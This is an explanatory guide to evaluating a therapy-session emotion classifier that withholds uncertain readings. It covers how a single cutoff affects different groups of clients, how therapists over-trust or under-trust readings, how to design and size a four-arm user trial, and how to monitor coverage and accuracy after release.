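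In 22 reviews covering 1,156 diagnostic studies, only 35 percent of the studies adequately reported whether they had inconclusive results. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* notes that up to 40 percent of a test's results can be indeterminate. Under STARD, the reporting standard for diagnostic studies, researchers should state how they handled these results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the version for AI, and its checklist keeps the same item. But researchers can satisfy the item by stating that they excluded indeterminate results, so readers still have to check how the exclusion affected the figures.

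### One cutoff for two groups of clients

The overall figures can hide large differences between groups of clients. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 test segments come from native speakers and 200 from people with a strong accent. The cutoff is the same for everyone:

| | Native speakers | Strong accent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no cutoff | 28.8% (230/800) | 50.0% (100/200) |
| Coverage | 55% (440/800) | 30% (60/200) |
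| Selective error | 15.9% (70/440) | 41.7% (25/60) |
| Right readings withheld | 35% (200/570) | 65% (65/100) |

Together these give the same 50 percent coverage and 19 percent selective error as before. But clients with a strong accent get fewer readings, and the ones they get are wrong two and a half times as often. The cutoff lowered the error rate in both groups but widened the gap between them from 21 to 26 percentage points. If the readings are independent, the difference in selective error is too large to be due to sampling chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 30 to 54 percent for clients with a strong accent and from 13 to 20 percent for the others.

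Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in five collections of photographs, chest X-rays and text (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). In one text task, lowering coverage from 100 to 50 percent raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next worst. In a task about hair colour, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the cutoff rose, because the classifier was wrong more often about that group's photographs when it was more confident.

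This can happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so an X-ray model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then has trouble with patients who have the fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis. An emotion classifier that equates laughter with happiness would have a similar problem with the client in segment 32. A higher cutoff would remove the readings of her faint smiles and keep those of her loudest laughs. If she laughs most when she is frightened, the remaining readings would be the least accurate.

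Changing the confidence score sometimes narrows coverage gaps between groups. Sahoo and colleagues had three models sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, with a cutoff meant to give 80 percent coverage. When they used a common score, the difference between the two largest raw outputs, the group with the lowest coverage fell 13 to 22 points below the average. When they used the largest raw output alone, the shortfall was 4 to 6 points, but overall error rose by about 2 points. On a second set of photographs, the same change raised error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points, and for one of the three models it worked no better than adding random noise to the original score.

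The comparison with noise is useful because developers can equalise coverage across groups by making the score less informative. If the system withheld readings at random, every group would have the same coverage and no group would benefit. Developers should therefore report coverage and selective error together for each group. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate, with a confidence interval, only if the system answered at least 25 of its cases. The strong-accent group meets this minimum, with 60 answered cases.

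Unequal coverage may have an innocent cause. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict how pupils will answer school questions and withhold about 20 percent of their predictions. They withheld 19 to 22 percent for every gender, but 15 to 18 percent for younger pupils and 22 to 29 percent for older ones. The researchers attribute this age difference to harder mathematics in the upper years and don't consider it unfair. That explanation is plausible for mathematics, but in therapy some clients may seem harder to read only because the training data included few people like them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups.

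Research on mental health tools has mostly kept the two checks apart. Riad and colleagues measured how well their speech models worked for different groups by dividing the lowest group's F1 by the overall F1. The average ratio was 0.86 for sex, 0.47 for education and 0.33 for age. For depression on the PHQ-9, the ratio for age was zero, which means that in at least one age group the model correctly identified nobody above the threshold. Only 19 test participants were above it, so that age group may have had nobody to identify. Riad and colleagues suggest that abstention could make up for such differences, but they don't report coverage by group, and the findings of Jones and colleagues give reason to doubt that it would.

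Developers should also check for differences between groups under the rule the clinic will use. Wu, Duan and Luo (2026), in *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, predicted which students would drop a course. Differences between groups depended on whether the college contacted everyone above a risk threshold or a fixed share of students, starting with those at highest risk.

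The most reliable remedy is to train a classifier that works about equally well for every group before any cutoff is applied. When Jones and colleagues trained models this way, withholding uncertain predictions improved accuracy in every group. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and for clients with a strong accent it probably also requires more recordings.

### Equal figures and unequal help

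A fair result on recordings doesn't guarantee that users benefit equally. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments with 600 people. In one, participants heard actors speak a short phrase and chose among eight emotions. Some saw a classifier's list of likely emotions, while others had no help.

An ordinary list raised the odds of a right answer by 34 percent for female voices and 36 percent for male ones. The researchers then adjusted the lists to contain the right emotion equally often for both, which many people would consider the fair design. With the adjusted lists, the improvement was 43 percent for female voices and 12 percent for male ones, and the second was no longer statistically significant. To equalize the hit rates, the system had to give one group longer lists, and people did better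 with short ones. The adjusted lists also gave the most unequal results in the other two tasks. Developers therefore need to test a display on people to know whether it is fair.

### Four outcomes of a reading

When a therapist sees a reading, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Reading is right | Reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist follows it | Justified acceptance | Over-trust |
| Therapist rejects it | Under-trust | Justified rejection |

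As in the puzzle experiment, the developers need two rates, the share of right readings that therapists follow and the share of wrong ones.

Overall accuracy can't replace these rates. Suppose a yes-or-no tool is right 75 percent of the time. With one display, therapists follow 90 percent of its right readings and 60 percent of its wrong ones. With another, they follow 80 percent of the right readings and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Both groups reach the right answer 77.5 percent of the time, but the first mostly goes along with the tool, while the second is much better at noticing its mistakes. If the tool got worse, the first group's accuracy would fall far more.

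A trust questionnaire is even less informative, because one rating covers all the readings. A therapist who follows every reading and one who follows only the correct ones could both answer "4 out of 5". A questionnaire is still worth including to find out why people dislike a display.

The two rates count a therapist as relying on a "sad" reading even if she would have said "sad" anyway. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that address this by asking for an answer before and after the reading is shown. One is how often people with a wrong first answer switch to a right reading, and the other is how often people with a right first answer keep it when the reading is wrong. Of the 22 studies in their review, 20 asked for a first answer. In a clinic, though, few therapists would write down an emotion before looking at the timeline, so a trial that makes them do so tests a different product.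 Comparing against a group without AI gives similar information, but only on average.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how the four outcomes can reveal a display's effect on whether people follow advice. In the study, 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical data. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. When the conclusions disagreed, they behaved as if they hadn't seen the conflict. The researchers had set the AI to be right 75 percent of the time in both cases, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, and the change could only come from the display. A session timeline that adds "voice and face agree" to a reading could have the same effect.

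### A trial with four arms

The hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is a good model for testing a display, with two changes: the system should withhold readings by its real cutoff instead of by hand, and the researchers should assign people to the no-AI condition at random too. That gives four arms:

| Arm | Readings that pass | Readings that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not shown | Not shown |
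| All readings | Shown | Shown as usual |
| Labelled | Shown | Shown with a low-confidence label |
| Withheld | Shown | Replaced by "No reading: too uncertain" |

Every therapist watches segments from the same pool, in random order, and chooses an emotion for each. The segments come from clients who consented and who reported their emotions before seeing any reading. A therapist follows a reading when they choose the same emotion as the system. Therapists without AI will sometimes choose the same wrong emotion as the system, so their rate is the baseline. If 30 percent choose it unaided and 50 percent choose it when they see the reading, the display accounts for 20 percentage points.

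Comparing the second and third arms shows the label's effect. Comparing the first and fourth on the withheld segments shows whether the notice changes people's judgment, as it seems to have done when hospital clinicians missed more conditions. Comparing the third and fourth shows whether therapists miss more when they can't see the system's guess.

The analysis should examine readings above and below the cutoff separately, because a combined average would hide any extra trust in the unlabelled ones. It should also compare the errors the label prevents with those it causes. The classifier's 500 weak readings include 235 wrong and 265 right ones. A label that made therapists 10 percentage points less likely to follow either kind would prevent about 24 cases of over-trust and cause about 27 cases of under-trust. Such a label is worth having only if over-trust is clearly the worse error.

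### How many therapists to recruit

Suppose therapists follow 50 percent of wrong weak readings without a label, and the developers want to be able to detect a fall to 40 percent. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of finding a real one (80 percent power). With $p_1$ = 0.50 and $p_2$ = 0.40, each arm needs about 385 decisions on wrong readings.

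If each therapist judges ten wrong readings, 39 therapists would seem to be enough. But some people follow almost everything and others almost nothing, so ten decisions from one person carry less information than ten from different people. The correction multiplies the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The trial then needs about 730 decisions, or about 73 therapists per arm and 292 in all.

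Showing each therapist more segments would reduce the number of therapists the trial needs, but never below about 39 per arm. If each therapist saw 20 wrong readings, the trial would need 56 therapists per arm, and with 40 it would need 47.

The assumed effect has a larger influence on the sample size. In the puzzle experiment, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered acceptance of wrong moves by only about 7 points. To detect a fall from 50 to 43 percent, the trial would need about 150 therapists per arm. Testing several comparisons also requires more therapists. If the developers want to draw conclusions from three comparisons and divide the 5 percent false-positive risk equally among them, they need about 98 per arm for the original 10-point difference. They would need fewer if they named one main comparison in advance, probably the label against no label, and treated the others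 as exploratory.

About 47 percent of the weak readings are wrong, so a therapist has to see about 21 of them to see ten wrong ones. Adding as many readings from above the cutoff brings the total to about 43 segments, or 14 minutes of video plus the time to answer, which is a reasonable workload. Only about four of the readings above the cutoff would be wrong, though. With 73 therapists per arm, the trial could detect a change of about 13 percentage points in how often therapists follow those wrong readings, but it would probably miss a smaller one. If the main worry is that therapists over-trust unlabelled readings, the developers should include more readings from above the cutoff.

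All these numbers are calculated as if the segments were interchangeable. If every therapist saw the same ten wrong readings, the result might depend on a single segment in which a smile made the wrong reading convincing. Drawing each therapist's ten from a pool of a hundred or more makes the result apply to more than a few segments. The analysis also has to allow for each therapist giving several answers. Cresswell and colleagues did this by treating each participant's answers as a cluster and adjusting for how hard each item was.

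### Watching the system after release

Before a new clinic shows anyone a reading, it can run the classifier in the background for a few weeks, as the stroke researchers did for a year. This shows whether coverage at the clinic resembles coverage in the test, and it gives the developers recordings for checking calibration.

Coverage, the share of readings that pass the cutoff, is the easiest measure to keep tracking because it needs no reference labels. If it jumps from 50 to 62 percent in the week the clinic changes its microphones, someone should find out why before therapists use those readings. The clinic should track coverage separately for each emotion and for each group the developers tested. Steady coverage doesn't guarantee steady accuracy, because accuracy can fall while scores stay the same.

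To find out whether accuracy has changed, the clinic has to check new readings against the same kind of reference label as in the original test. It could draw a random sample of both shown and withheld readings every few months, taking a few segments from each of many clients. The sample can't be very small, because if 19 of 100 shown readings are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 13 to 28 percent. With 400 readings, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way.

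Overrides, where a therapist marks a reading as wrong, are useful, but they count only the errors that therapists noticed. If therapists override 5 percent of unlabelled readings and the random check shows that 19 percent are wrong, they are catching at most about a quarter of the errors. The override rate could fall because the classifier has improved or because therapists have stopped checking, and the clinic needs the random check to tell which.

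The cutoff needs to be retested every time the model is updated. Halil and colleagues warn that BrainScan's scores may not be comparable between versions, and the company doesn't disclose its threshold, so a hospital might not notice if either changed. Versions are easy to mix up, as their own study shows. The paper says it used version 1.4, released on 8 July 2025, throughout, but the scans date from January onwards, so the earlier ones must have gone through an older version or been reanalysed later. A clinic can avoid this confusion by storing the model version, score and cutoff with every reading. Before an update, the developers should run the new version on the saved test segments, compare coverage and selective error overall and by group, and reset the cutoff if necessary.

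Several signs suggest that therapists are ignoring the label:

- They override labelled readings no more often than unlabelled ones, although 47 percent of the labelled readings are wrong and only 19 percent of the others.
- They used to rewatch most labelled segments and now rewatch them no more often than the rest.
- Their notes repeat labelled readings without any hint of doubt.
- In a repeat of the original test, they follow more wrong labelled readings than they did before release.

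A therapist may also do the opposite and treat "uncertain" as "wrong". If she overrides nearly every labelled reading, she loses most of the 53 percent that are right.

None of these signs is proof on its own. For example, a therapist who remembers the session well may not need to rewatch a segment. The repeat test is the most informative because the right answers are known, and it can be part of staff training. Nobody should plant wrong readings in a real client's timeline to see who notices.

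If therapists do ignore the label, the most likely reason is that there are too many labels. At 50 percent coverage, a session of 200 segments has 100 labels, and a therapist with 15 minutes can rewatch 45 of the labeled segments. The clinic could label weak readings only in segments where a wrong reading would change the notes, and withhold the other weak readings. Because this would change the display, the developers would have to test it with users again.
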